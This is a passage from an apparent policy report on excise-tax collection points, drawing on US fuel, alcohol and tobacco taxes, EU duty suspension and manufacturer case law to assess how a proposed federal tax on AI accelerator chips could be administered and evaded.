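From January 1988, the gasoline tax was due when the fuel left the refinery or, if it went in bulk to a registered terminal, when it left the terminal. The Treasury expected the number of taxpayers to fall from about 8,200 to between 200 and 300. According to Peters, it actually fell from about 8,000 to 1,000. More firms than that could still buy gasoline untaxed. The IRS had about 2,200 on its register in 1989, according to counts GAO collected, and more than half of them blended gasohol, a mixture of gasoline and alcohol.

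The Treasury also forecast that the move would eliminate about 80% of evasion and raise $200 million a year. That gain is not clear from gasoline tax deposits in the main highway fund, which were about $7.5 billion in 1987, $8.1 billion in 1989 and $7.8 billion in 1990. GAO could not determine whether the reform had worked. A Treasury official told GAO that the available statistics could not detect evasion below about 10 billion gallons a year, which was worth $910 million in tax at the 1988 rate. A $200 million gain would therefore not have shown up in those statistics.

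Some fraud also moved upstream with the tax. New York investigators told GAO that organised evaders had come to own or control terminals, and others ran daisy chains among companies trading fuel inside a terminal. Congress responded in 1990 by taxing gasoline whenever it crossed the rack, even if someone had already paid tax on it, and allowing a refund for any double payment. The IRS then proposed making the "position holder", the firm that has a contract to store the fuel at the terminal, liable for the tax. The terminal operator would share liability if the position holder was not registered, which gave the operator a reason to check its customers. Because the position holder was liable, the IRS did not have to establish who owned the gasoline just before it reached the truck.

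GAO suggested that Congress consider moving collection of the gasoline tax up to the refinery, where about 318 refiners and importers would have paid more than 90% of it. The oil industry's trade association objected that companies would have to pay the tax weeks before they could recover it from customers, at a cost of up to 4 cents a barrel, or $100 million a year across the industry. It also warned that Gulf Coast refiners would lose business in the Northeast to foreign suppliers, whose fuel would be taxed only on arrival. A study for independent terminal operators estimated that disadvantage at 2 cents a barrel, at a time when gasoline prices moved by far more than that every day. Congress left the gasoline tax at the terminal. GAO later noted that officials' best estimate of gasoline tax evasion was considerably higher than what moving collection to the refinery would have cost the industry.

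### Diesel and the red dye

Diesel posed another problem because only about half of it was taxable. Farmers, builders and households burned the rest off the road, and heating oil can also power a truck. Refiners cannot know how buyers will use the fuel, so a tax at the refinery would have produced an overwhelming number of refund claims, according to Peters.

Congress first moved the diesel tax from retailers to wholesalers in 1988. An IRS agent told the Montana Legislature (1993) that this cut the agency's contacts from 5,600 to fewer than 300, and that the administrative savings alone were "dramatic". These numbers probably cover one region. But registered wholesalers could still trade diesel untaxed, as gasoline wholesalers had done, and the fraud continued.

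In January 1994, the diesel tax moved to the terminal rack. Any diesel that left a terminal untaxed now had to contain dye, which after September 1994 was always red. Inspectors could find red fuel by sampling a truck's tank, and a driver caught with it on the highway faced a fine of at least $1,000. In January 1995, officials checked more than 16,000 trucks in 21 states and proposed over $200,000 in penalties, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Fuel Tax Evasion Summary*.

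This time revenue rose substantially. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996) reports that diesel tax collections rose by about $1.2 billion, or 22.5%, between 1993 and 1994, excluding the effect of a higher tax rate. Highway use grew by only about 2.2%. After subtracting refunds and an allowance for economic growth, the Treasury attributed $600–700 million to better compliance. That is 11–13% of the previous year's collections, and it implies that leakage fell by roughly ten percentage points.

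| Reform | Who paid before | Who paid after | Number of taxpayers | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline, 1988 | Wholesalers and retail chains | Refiners, importers and terminal operators | About 8,000 to about 1,000 | No clear trend |
| Diesel, 1988 | Retailers | Wholesalers | 5,600 contacts to fewer than 300, in one IRS agent's account | Temporary rise in 1989, partly from earlier payment |
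| Diesel, 1994 | Wholesalers | Position holders at terminals | Fewer, but the official reports give no count | Up $1.2 billion, including $600–700 million from compliance |

The states also gained revenue, although many had not changed where they collected their own fuel taxes. The Federal Highway Administration's *Revenue Impact of Diesel Fuel Dyeing* reports that the amount of diesel on which states collected tax rose by 6.9% in 1994, nearly twice the expected growth. If half of that increase came from better compliance, the states collected more than $150 million that they would otherwise have lost.

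### What did the dye do by itself?

The 1994 increase in revenue came from the combination of a new collection point, the dye, and roadside checks. Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, tried to measure the effect of the dye by comparing sales of diesel and heating oil. The two fuels are nearly identical, but only diesel for road use is taxed. If truckers had been burning heating oil to avoid the tax, the dye should have raised recorded sales of diesel and lowered those of heating oil by a similar amount.

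Marion and Muehlegger found that diesel sales rose by 26% after dyeing began, while heating oil sales fell by a similar amount. A mild winter could reduce heating oil sales, and a strong economy could increase diesel sales, but neither would normally produce two changes of similar size. The shift was also larger in states with higher fuel taxes, where evasion had been more profitable. Some of the shift may not reflect reduced evasion, because certain exempt users, such as bus companies, bought taxed fuel and claimed refunds when their suppliers did not stock dyed fuel.

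Evasion had also reduced the revenue gained from tax increases. Marion and Muehlegger estimate that before the dye was introduced, a 10% increase in the diesel tax rate raised revenue by about 6%, compared with about 8.5% if there had been no evasion.

The first dyeing rules, which the Environmental Protection Agency issued for high-sulphur diesel, took effect in October 1993, only three months before the collection point moved, so it is hard to tell how much of the long-run gain came from each change. The fall in heating oil sales suggests that the dye produced much of it, because dye exposes fuel that someone bought for one use and burned for another. A tax at the rack cannot expose this misuse unless the exempt fuel is marked in some way.

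### Diesel taxes in different states

State diesel taxes allow a more direct test of whether the collection point matters. Some states collected the tax from retailers, others collected it from distributors or their suppliers, and several switched. *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2016) used these differences to estimate how much of the tax reached the pump price. Pass-through was substantially higher when states collected the tax upstream of the retailer, and states also took in more revenue.

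Evasion would produce both results, as with the house painters in Logue and Slemrod's example. Once an upstream supplier has paid the tax, every filling station has to cover it, so drivers pay more even though the tax rate has not changed. A government that moves a chip tax to a stage with less evasion should likewise expect some of the extra revenue to come from buyers.

The comparison has two limits. First, states that moved collection upstream often tightened other rules at the same time. The Treasury's 1987 report lists six states that had recently changed their collection points, of which five had also restricted untaxed sales and some had introduced stricter licensing and larger penalties. Second, firms upstream of retailers are not only fewer but also larger and better at keeping records, so the effect of having fewer taxpayers is hard to separate from the effect of these other differences.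 For chips, this matters most when two stages have similar numbers of firms. The diesel results favour collecting the tax from designers rather than from a long list of server builders, but they give little help in choosing between designers and packagers.

### Registration, bonds and terminal reports

The federal system still relies on registration, bonds, dye and reports from terminals. A firm must register before it can hold or trade untaxed fuel in bulk, and the IRS can require a bond for registration. Bonds are more useful than they were in the 1980s because the position holder is now easy to identify and the IRS has far fewer companies to search.

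The IRS can check position holders' tax returns against reports from the terminals. Under a system called ExSTARS, approved terminals report all the petroleum that enters and leaves, and the destination state of each load from the rack. Florida had already built a simpler system for gasoline, which matched one firm's purchases with another's sales. That system exposed a Miami vendor that was understating its sales, but state officials could not show that it had significantly raised revenue.

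Companies bear much of the cost of such reporting. A 1993 government study cited by GAO estimated that a national tracking system would cost the government $3.6 million a year to run and the private sector $18.6 million. Congress later gave the IRS $31 million over six years to develop a wider system that includes ExSTARS. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The Fuel Excise Tax Compliance Program Has Made Significant Progress* (2009) reports that by 2009 the IRS required firms to file these reports electronically and had assessed almost $135 million through fuel tax examinations.

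### Evasion after the reforms

Evaders turned to products that the new rules did not cover. In 1994, kerosene left terminals untaxed and undyed, so a dishonest retailer could mix one gallon of it with two gallons of taxed diesel and sell all three at the full price. Marion and Muehlegger found that sales of kerosene and jet fuel rose after diesel dyeing began. By 2002, the dyeing rules covered kerosene, but jet fuel could still leave a terminal undyed and untaxed. A consultancy cited by Peters estimated the potential loss from jet fuel at up to $9.2 billion over ten years. That upper figure came partly from the gap between the jet fuel that refineries produced and the amount that airlines used, but exports and other lawful factors explained some of the gap. When Florida began taxing aviation fuel at the rack, its collections rose by 21.4% in the first year.

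Collecting the tax early also means refunding it later for untaxed uses, and some people filed false refund claims. In Houston in 1991, promoters who had paid no fuel tax recruited people to lend their names and Social Security numbers to about 800 false returns claiming $1.8 million in fuel tax credits. They received $1.3 million before the government caught them. In the first five months of 1994, IRS auditors in California flagged about 10,500 returns with large fuel credits, judged 87% of them fraudulent, and stopped most of the payments. Moving a tax upstream therefore increases the need to check refunds, unless nearly every use of the product is taxable.

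Imports were another weakness. In 2002, several federal agencies collected information on imported fuel, but no one combined it. A barge could unload part of its cargo into trucks before it reached the terminal, and fuel declared as an export could return to the country unreported. Peters told the Senate that officials had not adequately addressed the problem.

### How similar are chips?

A fuel terminal is a good collection point because almost all fuel has to pass through one, however many times it has changed hands on paper. The nearest equivalent for an accelerator is the packager's final test, which every finished unit must pass. The IRS can inspect tanks and seize property at American fuel terminals, but the packagers are mostly in Taiwan. Unless Taiwan's government helped, the IRS would depend on the packager's or designer's records and could inspect the goods only when they reached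 an American port. Most accelerators for American data centres would be imported, and officials found imports the hardest route to control for fuel.

Chips are also much easier to smuggle. Evading the federal tax on an 8,000-gallon truckload of diesel was worth $1,920 in the mid-1990s, according to GAO. With a tax of $3,000 per chip, smuggling one accelerator in a suitcase would evade more tax than that. However, fuel auditors had to reconstruct sales of a product that no longer existed, whereas an accelerator stays in a data centre for years and has a serial number that officials could check against a list of taxed units. Like the red dye, the list would help officials identify untaxed goods, but only if they could enter the data centre or require its owner to report which chips it contained.

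The incentive to evade the tax would vary along the supply chain. Peters put the normal profit on a gallon of fuel at a few cents, compared with about 45 cents of federal and state tax on diesel, so evaders could multiply their profits. In the previous section's example, the designer sells an accelerator for $24,000 more than it costs to build, and a $3,000 tax is an eighth of that difference. The server builder adds about $4,500 of other equipment, most of which it has to buy. Evading the $3,000 tax could easily be worth more than its entire profit on the sale, much as it was for a fuel wholesaler in the 1980s.

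The oil industry's objection to early payment would also apply to chips, but the cost would be small. At an interest rate of 5%, paying $3,000 of tax ten weeks before the sale costs the designer about $29, or a tenth of 1% of a $30,000 price. Duty suspension could remove that cost, but gasoline's history is a reason to limit it to a few firms with substantial assets. Congress introduced untaxed trading in 1959 to make competition fairer for independent wholesalers, and by the 1980s it had given organised crime a way to steal the tax.

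Congress could not count on a new chip tax to produce a gain like that of 1994, because much of that money came from ending fraud that had built up under a poorly designed fuel tax, and a new tax would have no such fraud to end. Evaders then replaced taxed diesel with kerosene and jet fuel, which is a more useful guide to what might happen with chips. The closest substitutes for accelerators are graphics cards made for video games, many of which can also run AI models. If the tax covered data centre chips but not those cards, some buyers would lawfully switch to the cards, and dishonest sellers would have a reason to label data centre chips as gaming cards.

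## How do tobacco and alcohol taxes rely on a few producers and importers?

The IRS collects fuel taxes at the terminal, partway between the refinery and the driver. The federal government collects alcohol and tobacco taxes earlier in the supply chain, from producers and importers. The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), a Treasury agency with about 500 employees, collects them from domestic producers, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) collects them on imports.

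### From the still to the loading dock

A company needs a federal permit before it can distil whiskey. Tobacco manufacturers and importers need one too, and TTB can refuse an applicant because of its finances, business experience or certain criminal convictions, according to TTB's *Proposed Information Collections; Comment Request (No. 97)* (2026). An alcohol producer must also submit a site plan that marks the bonded areas, where it may keep goods before paying tax on them. These areas are named for the bond that guarantees the tax, although Congress has exempted many small alcohol producers from posting one.

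The tax on spirits arises as soon as the distiller makes them, but it is due only when they leave bonded premises, so whiskey can age for years before the tax is paid. Until then, the plant's owner is liable for the tax on everything stored there and sends TTB a monthly report of its stocks.

Suppose a distillery makes 1,000 proof gallons of whiskey (a proof gallon is a gallon at 50% alcohol) and sells it to a bottler with its own bonded premises. The bottler applies to receive the whiskey untaxed and becomes liable for the tax when the whiskey leaves the distillery. If the whiskey disappears on the way, TTB can demand the tax from the bottler, which it has already vetted. When the bottler ships the bottles to a wholesaler, it owes $13,500, at the full rate of $13.50 per proof gallon. It files a return twice a month, or every quarter if it owes TTB no more than $50,000 a year. The wholesaler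 and the shop owe no federal excise, so TTB doesn't need to track each bottle to the drinker.

Cigarettes are taxed in much the same way. The manufacturer owes about $1.01 a pack when it removes them from the factory for sale in the United States. It can also send them untaxed to an export warehouse. TTB counts about 65 of these warehouses and uses their inventory reports to work out how much tax each owner would owe if the cigarettes went missing. Manufacturers can remove products for experiments without paying tax, as long as they record who received them. Chip designers would probably want a similar rule for engineering samples.

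TTB also monitors some things it does not tax. Owners must register their stills, and export warehouses report their stocks of processed tobacco because illegal cigarette makers could use it. If designers paid a chip tax, Congress could likewise require memory makers to report their shipments of high-bandwidth memory. Auditors could use those reports to make a second estimate of how many accelerators the designers had made.

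### Who pays, and what does it cost to collect?

Importers paid about a quarter of federal alcohol and tobacco taxes in the year to September 2025, according to TTB's *Tax Collections* (2026).

| Product | Paid by domestic producers | Paid by importers | Importers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | $7.40 billion | $1.54 billion | 17% |
| Spirits | $4.31 billion | $2.46 billion | 36% |
| Beer | $2.30 billion | $0.73 billion | 24% |
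| Wine | $0.57 billion | $0.44 billion | 43% |
| Total | $14.59 billion | $5.18 billion | 26% |

Importers pay a rising share of tobacco taxes. In one year, tax on imported tobacco grew by 47%, while tax on domestic tobacco fell by 11%. Importers would pay a far larger share of an accelerator tax from the start, so customs would have a larger role than it has for whiskey or cigarettes.

A few producers pay most of the domestic alcohol tax. In 2024, 5,192 plants held permits to make or bottle beverage spirits. The 50 largest accounted for about 91% of the spirits on which tax was due, based on averages in TTB's *Distilled Spirits Permit Counts and Average Removals by Year* (2025), and 2,746 plants reported none. In 2012 there were only 905 plants, and the 38 largest accounted for 97%. The craft distilling boom therefore left TTB with almost six times as many plants to supervise and very little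 extra revenue. Beer and wine are somewhat less concentrated. The Congressional Research Service's *Alcohol Excise Taxes* (2024) reports that 14 breweries make 65% of American beer and 14 wineries make 54% of the wine.

TTB has nearly 44,000 taxpayers across all its taxes, which include one on firearms and ammunition. It regulates more than 132,000 businesses, but many are wholesalers that owe no excise. In an older count in TTB's *Large Taxpayer Audits* (2019), fewer than 400 of about 5,000 taxpayers paid roughly 99% of the tax. The number of taxpayers has since multiplied, so the exact proportions are out of date.

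Large taxpayers usually pay on time. Their payment rate was 99.5% in 2025, according to TTB's *Annual Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), though only 90% of their operational reports arrived by the deadline. Unpaid tax is hard to recover. Taxpayers owed TTB $494 million at the end of the year, including old debts, interest and penalties, and the agency expected to lose $368 million of it. It expected to recover almost none of the $53 million that criminals owed in restitution.

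TTB collected $199 for every dollar it spent on collection in 2025, down from $375 in 2021, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. The ratio fell because Americans bought fewer taxed cigarettes while the agency spent more on computer systems and field enforcement. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of an agency's efficiency, and a chip tax that raised a lot per unit could have a better one even if officials ran it badly.

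TTB's figures imply that it spends about $77 million on collection, or roughly $1,750 per taxpayer. This report's earlier net revenue example assumed a much higher cost, $1 million for each firm that remits a chip tax. TTB's average includes thousands of tiny breweries that auditors rarely visit, and a chip company's accounts would be much more complicated. But even at 100 times TTB's average, collecting from 200 server builders instead of ten designers would cost only about $33 million more a year, far less than the $120 million of additional uncollected tax in the earlier example.

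A tax is also easier to collect when few people can make the product. When Prohibition ended in 1933, Congress kept spirits taxes low enough for legal distillers to compete with bootleggers. Bootleggers still sold an estimated 45 million gallons in 1934, compared with 68 million gallons of taxed spirits, and the Congressional Research Service notes that their market began to shrink only after the government assigned more than 1,000 agents to the problem. A chip tax would face almost no illegal production, because only a handful of foundries can make a leading accelerator, whereas anyone can build a still.

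### Large companies and loopholes

Large producers seldom hide their sales from TTB, but they use gaps in the law. One gap involves drawback, a refund of duty or tax on exported goods. American law lets an importer claim drawback even if it exports a similar product instead of the one it imported.

Suppose a company imports 100 gallons of red wine and pays $107 in excise. It also makes 100 gallons of similar wine in California and exports it directly from bonded premises, so it never owes tax on that wine. It then claims back 99% of the $107 because it has exported wine, leaving the Treasury with $1.07 in tax on the 100 gallons drunk in the United States. CBP, which paid these claims without checking whether anyone had paid tax on the exported wine, estimated that the practice could have cost $55 million in 2015, when the tax on imported wine raised $335 million. Almost all the claims came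 from the 20 largest wine importers. In 2018, the Treasury and CBP issued a rule to end this "double drawback", but the Congressional Research Service reports that federal courts struck it down.

This scheme would work even better with accelerators, because two units of the same model are more alike than two red wines. A designer could import taxed accelerators from Taiwan, export untaxed ones from an American packaging plant, and claim a refund of the tax on the imports. Congress could prevent this by refunding tax only on a unit whose serial number appears on an earlier tax return.

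Lower rates for small producers have created another gap. A small brewer pays $3.50 a barrel on its first 60,000 barrels, while the largest brewers pay up to $18 a barrel. Since 2017, brewers have been able to transfer untaxed beer to unrelated brewers, so a large company can brew the beer and a small one can package it and pay the lower rate. On 60,000 barrels, the difference is as much as $870,000 a year. An exemption for small chip companies would encourage similar arrangements unless the law specified which of the firms that work on a chip counts as its producer.

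In 2009, Congress set the tax on roll-your-own tobacco at $24.78 a pound and the tax on pipe tobacco, which is hard to distinguish from it, at $2.83. TTB reports that manufacturers and price-sensitive smokers moved to products with lower taxes. Nvidia responded to American export controls in a similar way, by designing chips such as the H800 to fall just below the performance limits. A tax that began at a performance threshold would give every chip designer a reason to do the same.

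When Congress raised alcohol taxes, it typically imposed a one-time "floor stocks" tax on goods already in warehouses, so that companies could not stockpile them at the old rate. A new chip tax would need a similar charge, because designers and cloud companies would have months to stockpile chips while the bill went through Congress.

### Duty suspension in the European Union

European countries set their own excise rates above common minimums, and goods move between them without border checks. A brewery in Belgium can send beer to a warehouse in France without paying Belgian duty, and the French importer pays French duty when it releases the beer for sale. EU law limits these untaxed movements to authorised firms and requires a guarantee that covers the duty while the goods are in transit.

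An electronic network called the Excise Movement and Control System tracks each load in four steps:

1. The Belgian warehouse sends its tax authority a draft document that describes the beer and names the recipient.
2. The authority checks the document, gives it a unique reference code and forwards it to the French authority. The driver carries the code.
3. The French warehouse reports what it received, normally within five working days of the beer's arrival.
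4. The report closes the movement and releases the guarantee. If no report comes, officials investigate, and the sender or its guarantor may have to pay the duty.

The sender therefore bears the risk until the recipient confirms delivery, whereas an American bottler takes it on as soon as the whiskey leaves the distillery. The European rule gives the sender a strong reason to check that its customer is genuine.

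Before 2010, the system ran on paper. In the 1990s, criminals took spirits out of British bonded warehouses, supposedly for export to continental Europe, sold them untaxed in Britain and sent back receipts with forged stamps. Britain lost hundreds of millions of pounds. Electronic messages made receipts harder to forge, but they match one firm's report with another's, and both firms may be lying. A dishonest warehouse can confirm a load that never arrived. Smugglers can also send several trucks under one reference code and confirm delivery only after the last truck arrives or an officer stops one. Exports from the EU have a similar weakness, because the customs office at the border may confirm an export without opening the truck.

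These frauds depend on one load of beer or spirits being able to pass for another. If a dispatch message listed the serial number of every accelerator, an officer could detect a second crate travelling under the same code, but only by opening it and checking the serial numbers against the message.

### State cigarette stamps

American states tax cigarettes too, but they collect further downstream. A licensed wholesaler buys stamps from the state and sticks one on each pack before selling it to shops. Most states use this method because the wholesaler knows where a pack will end up, while a manufacturer in North Carolina may not. The stamp shows which state the wholesaler has paid.

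Large differences between state tax rates make cigarette smuggling profitable. New York raised its tax to $5.35 a pack in 2023, when Missouri's was 17 cents. A smuggler who bought a case of 600 packs in Missouri and sold it in New York would avoid about $3,100 in tax, even though every manufacturer and wholesaler had paid in full. In 2015, a committee of the National Academies estimated that illicit sales made up between 8.5% and 21% of the American cigarette market and cost state and local governments between $3 billion and $7 billion a year. The range is wide because researchers have to infer smuggling from surveys, sales figures and the stamps on discarded packs.

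Collecting the tax from manufacturers would not remove this incentive as long as state rates differed. The federal tax is the same in every state, so nobody can avoid it by driving cigarettes from Missouri to New York.

A federal chip tax would also be uniform within the country, so the tax difference that mattered would be between the United States and everywhere else. At $3,000 per accelerator, smuggling one unit would save about as much tax as smuggling that case of cigarettes. People already smuggle chips for larger gains, and American prosecutors have charged several people with sending Nvidia GPUs to China in breach of export controls. However, accelerators and cigarettes have very different buyers. Thousands of corner shops can sell untaxed cigarettes for cash, while five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity and have audited accounts, warranties and reputations to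 protect. Smuggled accelerators would be more likely to go to small cloud firms, which have a limited share of the market.

Legal avoidance would be a more serious problem than smuggling. A smoker has to bring the cigarette home, but an AI developer in California can rent a chip that stays in Canada or Malaysia. If the tax applied only to accelerators that entered the United States, a company could avoid it by putting its next data centre abroad, and tax stamps and border checks would not prevent this.

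### Track-and-trace

Ordinary paper stamps are easy to counterfeit and hard to tell apart. In 2005, California introduced encrypted stamps, which inspectors could scan in a shop to see who had bought the stamp and when. The state's tax board later estimated that cigarette tax evasion had fallen by more than a third. California had also begun licensing tobacco retailers shortly before, so the drop cannot be attributed to the new stamps alone.

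The EU went further in 2019 by putting a unique code on each pack of cigarettes and having firms record every movement from the factory to the last company before the shop. If police find smuggled packs, the code shows which company last held them lawfully, which a stamp from a roll of thousands may not show. The system does not cover cigarettes from factories that never joined it, and these cigarettes are a large part of the illegal trade.

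Chips have an advantage because their serial numbers could serve as the codes and no outside factory makes passable copies. However, there is no complete record of who bought each chip. Designers have records of their own sales, but they often lose track of chips sold to a reseller or server builder.

### Registering alcohol producers abroad

TTB has recently had to enrol foreign manufacturers, which a chip tax would probably also require. In 2017, Congress cut tax rates on limited quantities of alcohol and let foreign producers assign the benefit to their American importers. A distiller's first 100,000 proof gallons each year are taxed at $2.70 a gallon instead of $13.50, which saves up to $1.08 million.

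At first, CBP gave importers the lower rate at the border, and foreign producers assigned their allowances by letter. A distillery could have promised the same 100,000 gallons to two importers. Congress moved the programme to TTB for goods entering from January 2023, and a temporary rule, TTB (2022), set out the new procedure.

The importer now pays CBP the full rate and claims the difference back from TTB after the end of the quarter. It can claim this refund only if the foreign producer has registered online and assigned it part of the allowance, according to TTB's summary of the rule. The producer receives an identification number, which the importer must put on both the customs entry and the refund claim, according to TTB. The software can then compare what the producer assigned, what customs recorded and what the importer is claiming.

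Importers filed about 11,000 claims in 2025, more than double what TTB had first expected. TTB paid out $318 million, equal to almost 9% of the tax on imported alcohol, and processed more than 99% of the claims within 45 days. The software approved 68% of eligible claims automatically, up from 19% the year before, when the feature was new. TTB still lists fraud involving the reduced rates among its main risks.

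These results show that foreign companies will register with an American tax agency when their customers get money for it. They are much weaker evidence that a foreign company would pay an American excise itself, because foreign distillers owe TTB nothing. Congress could copy the incentive by charging importers a high default tax on each accelerator, say $6,000, and refunding $3,000 if a registered packager had reported its serial number. Importers would then insist on buying from registered packagers. Waiting four and a half months for the refund would cost them about $56 per accelerator at 5% interest.

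A chip programme would also need to enrol far fewer firms than TTB, which deals with wineries and distilleries all over the world. Checking reports from plants in Taiwan would again be the weak point. TTB can refuse refunds on a dishonest distillery's whisky, but it has little other leverage. TSMC would have more to lose, because it sells mainly to American customers and has billions of dollars invested in factories in Arizona.

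## Who is the manufacturer when one firm designs a chip and another makes it?

Nvidia designs and sells its accelerators but TSMC makes them, so it is unclear which company is the manufacturer. TTB usually doesn't have this problem with whiskey, because the distiller holds the permit and runs the still. American manufacturers' excises on goods such as tyres, coal, firearms and sporting goods fall on the "manufacturer, producer, or importer". If Congress taxed accelerators in the same words, the IRS and the courts would have to decide whether Nvidia or TSMC was the manufacturer. Their decision would also determine which price is taxed. A 10% tax would raise $3,000 on the designer's $30,000 sale, but only $600 on a contractor's $6,000 charge for building the accelerator.

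### The rule on materials and title

The general definition of a manufacturer, in Treasury regulation 26 CFR 48.0-2 (eCFR, *Manufacturers and Retailers Excise Taxes*), includes anyone who produces a taxable article by processing materials, changing their form, or assembling two or more articles. Read alone, this definition fits a foundry or a packager much better than a company that only designs chips.

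A second paragraph covers goods made to order. If a customer supplies the materials and keeps title to them and to the finished article, the customer, not the contractor, is the manufacturer. Title means legal ownership, regardless of who holds the goods. A designer that sends its own dies and memory to a packager, and owns the accelerators that come back, is therefore the manufacturer even though the packager assembled them.

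The tax generally becomes due when the manufacturer passes title to a buyer or starts using the article itself. The contract of sale usually determines when title passes. The regulation gives the materials rule as an example of "certain circumstances" in which the customer is the manufacturer, so courts have been free to find others.

### Sun visors, cameras and rubber springs

In *Charles Peckat Mfg. Co. v. Jarecki* (1952), the Seventh Circuit held that a company with no factory was the manufacturer of the car sun visors it sold. Charles Peckat Manufacturing owned a patent on the visor's bracket. In 1948 it paid Davis Stamping $6.30 for each finished visor and sold it to distributors for $8.08. Peckat argued that Davis was the manufacturer, and sued to recover the tax on the $1.78 difference. Davis had bought the steel, but Peckat owned the dies and tools, had to cover the cost of unused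 steel if it cancelled an order, and could stop Davis from selling the patented visors to anyone else. The judges compared Davis's role to piecework. They also cited a Supreme Court case in which a steel company owed tax as the manufacturer of artillery shells for Britain, even though it performed only one of the nine operations itself.

Polaroid had even less to do with making its cameras. Its contractor, Greist, bought all the materials, employed all the workers, controlled the production methods, and held title until Polaroid had approved samples from each day's output. The First Circuit nevertheless held Polaroid liable for the 10% camera tax in *Polaroid Corp. v. United States* (1956). Because of Polaroid's patents, Greist could not lawfully sell the cameras to anyone else, and the majority held that handing them to the only company entitled to sell them was not a "sale". The trial judge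 had also reasoned that a tax on Greist's price would leave out the value of the patents, because Greist paid Polaroid no royalties, while an independent manufacturer would have paid them and included them in its price.

Judge Woodbury dissented. He wrote that, in ordinary language, Greist was the manufacturer and Polaroid was a wholesaler, and that the majority had extended a tax on the factory price to the wholesaler's markup.

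Woodbury's view fits better with a later case about rubber cylinders that fit inside car springs. Air Lift, a company with 12 to 16 employees, held the patent on this use and bought the cylinders from two much larger rubber companies. The rubber companies bore the risks of production and could sell the same cylinders for other purposes, such as boat bumpers. In *Air Lift Co. v. United States* (1968), a federal district court in Michigan found that the rubber companies were the manufacturers, and observed that Congress could easily have taxed patent owners if it had wanted to. The Sixth Circuit upheld the decision by two votes to one in *The Air Lift Company, Inc. v. United States of America* (1969). The dissenting judge would have followed the Polaroid case, because the rubber companies could not sell the cylinders as car accessories without Air Lift's consent.

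The IRS has tried to turn these cases into a test. Under *Rev. Rul. 58-134* (1958), a patent owner is generally the manufacturer if it controls how many articles the contractor makes and has exclusive rights to the output. The ruling concerned a contractor that could sell its surplus car parts within an assigned territory. The patent owner owed tax on the parts it took, and the contractor owed tax on those it sold to others. In *Rev. Rul. 76-181* (1976), a company sold its patents on a part to a customer but remained liable for the tax because it kept a permanent licence to make the part and sell it widely.

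The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 78-34* (1978) shows that the firm a contract names as the manufacturer is not always the one liable for the tax. A company designed a pistol and hired a contractor to make it. Their contract named the contractor as the manufacturer liable for the tax, and required it to buy the materials and bear the cost of defects. The IRS still held the designer liable because it controlled how many pistols were made and how they were distributed.

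| Product and year | Who bought the raw materials | Could the contractor sell the goods to others? | Who was liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun visors, 1952 | Contractor | No | Patent owner |
| Cameras, 1956 | Contractor | No | Patent owner |
| Car part, 1958 | Contractor | Surplus only, in one territory | Each company on the parts it sold |
| Rubber cylinders, 1968 | Contractor | Yes, for other uses | Contractor |
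| Car part, 1976 | Contractor | Yes, except under the customer's brand | Contractor |
| Pistols, 1978 | Contractor | No | Designer |

The contractor bought the raw materials in all six disputes, so ownership of materials cannot explain the different results. Whether the contractor was free to sell to others explains them much better. *Contract manufacturing*, a law firm's note at projectfinance.law, reduces the excise test to materials and title, which would give the wrong answer for the visors, the cameras and the pistols. In *The Queen v. Rexair of Canada Ltd* (1956), the Exchequer Court of Canada also held a company liable for tax on appliances that another firm made solely for it under its parent company's patents.

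### Who owns an accelerator while it is being made?

Chip companies keep most of their supply contracts confidential, but ownership usually follows the pattern in the first section's table.

The rule on materials and title does not make the designer the manufacturer of the wafer, because the designer supplies no silicon and the foundry owns the wafer until delivery. The Polaroid decision probably would, because the foundry cannot sell Nvidia's dies to AMD. Polaroid was held to be the manufacturer of its cameras even though it had no patents on the process for making them. A foundry might not win, then, by arguing that it owns the manufacturing process, even though that process is far more valuable than the one Greist used to make Polaroid's cameras.

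The memory maker supplies several designers. It would be the manufacturer of the memory under any of these tests, but that would matter only if Congress taxed memory separately.

At the packaging stage, the designer usually owns both the dies and the memory. This arrangement is close to the regulation's example, so the designer is very likely the manufacturer of the finished accelerator. The main uncertainty is that the packager supplies the base and some other materials.

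When TSMC makes the wafers, packages the chips and sends a single bill, it may hold title to the dies until it delivers the finished part. The IRS would then have to rely on the designer's control over quantities and sales. The IRS would probably win, since its own rulings favour it, but none of the three appeals court decisions binds judges in California, where Nvidia and AMD are based.

Google's TPUs could have two manufacturers. Suppose Google controls the design and has first claim on the chips, and Broadcom has permission to sell some of them to Anthropic. Under the 1958 ruling on car parts, Google would be the manufacturer of the TPUs it takes, and Broadcom of those it sells to Anthropic.

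### Two contracts for the same chip

Suppose a designer has its accelerators made and packaged in Arizona, so none are imported. The selling price, the build cost and the 10% tax rate are the same as before.

| Term | Contract 1 | Contract 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | The designer buys the dies and memory and keeps title during packaging | The foundry buys everything and owns the accelerator until delivery |
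| Quantity | The designer decides | The foundry can make more than the designer orders |
| Other customers | None | The foundry has a permanent licence to sell the same accelerator |
| Unused materials | The designer pays | The foundry pays |
| Likely manufacturer | Designer | Foundry |
| Taxed price | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Tax per accelerator | $3,000 | $600 |

On one million accelerators, the second contract would cost the Treasury $2.4 billion. The tax base would also change far more than in the older cases. Peckat was arguing over 22% of its selling price, while the designer here could remove 80% of its price from the tax base.

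A designer would be reluctant to sign the second contract as written. It would save the designer $2,400 in tax on each accelerator, but the foundry could then undercut the designer on a product that earns $24,000 more than it costs to build. A narrower licence would be more tempting. The rubber companies in the Air Lift case could not sell their cylinders as car accessories, but two courts still treated the companies as the manufacturers because they could sell the cylinders for boats and vending machines. A designer might likewise let its foundry sell accelerators only for use in medical scanners, where the designer expects few sales. The IRS would argue that the licence was a sham, but the designer could cite Air Lift.

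The 1978 pistol ruling indicates that nothing would change if the first contract also had a clause naming the foundry as the manufacturer.

### The medical device tax

The closest recent test of these rules was a 2.3% tax on medical devices, which applied to sales from 2013 to 2015. Congress then suspended the tax and repealed it in December 2019, according to the IRS's *Medical Device Excise Tax*. Device companies often use contract manufacturers, so they wanted to know which firm would owe the tax.

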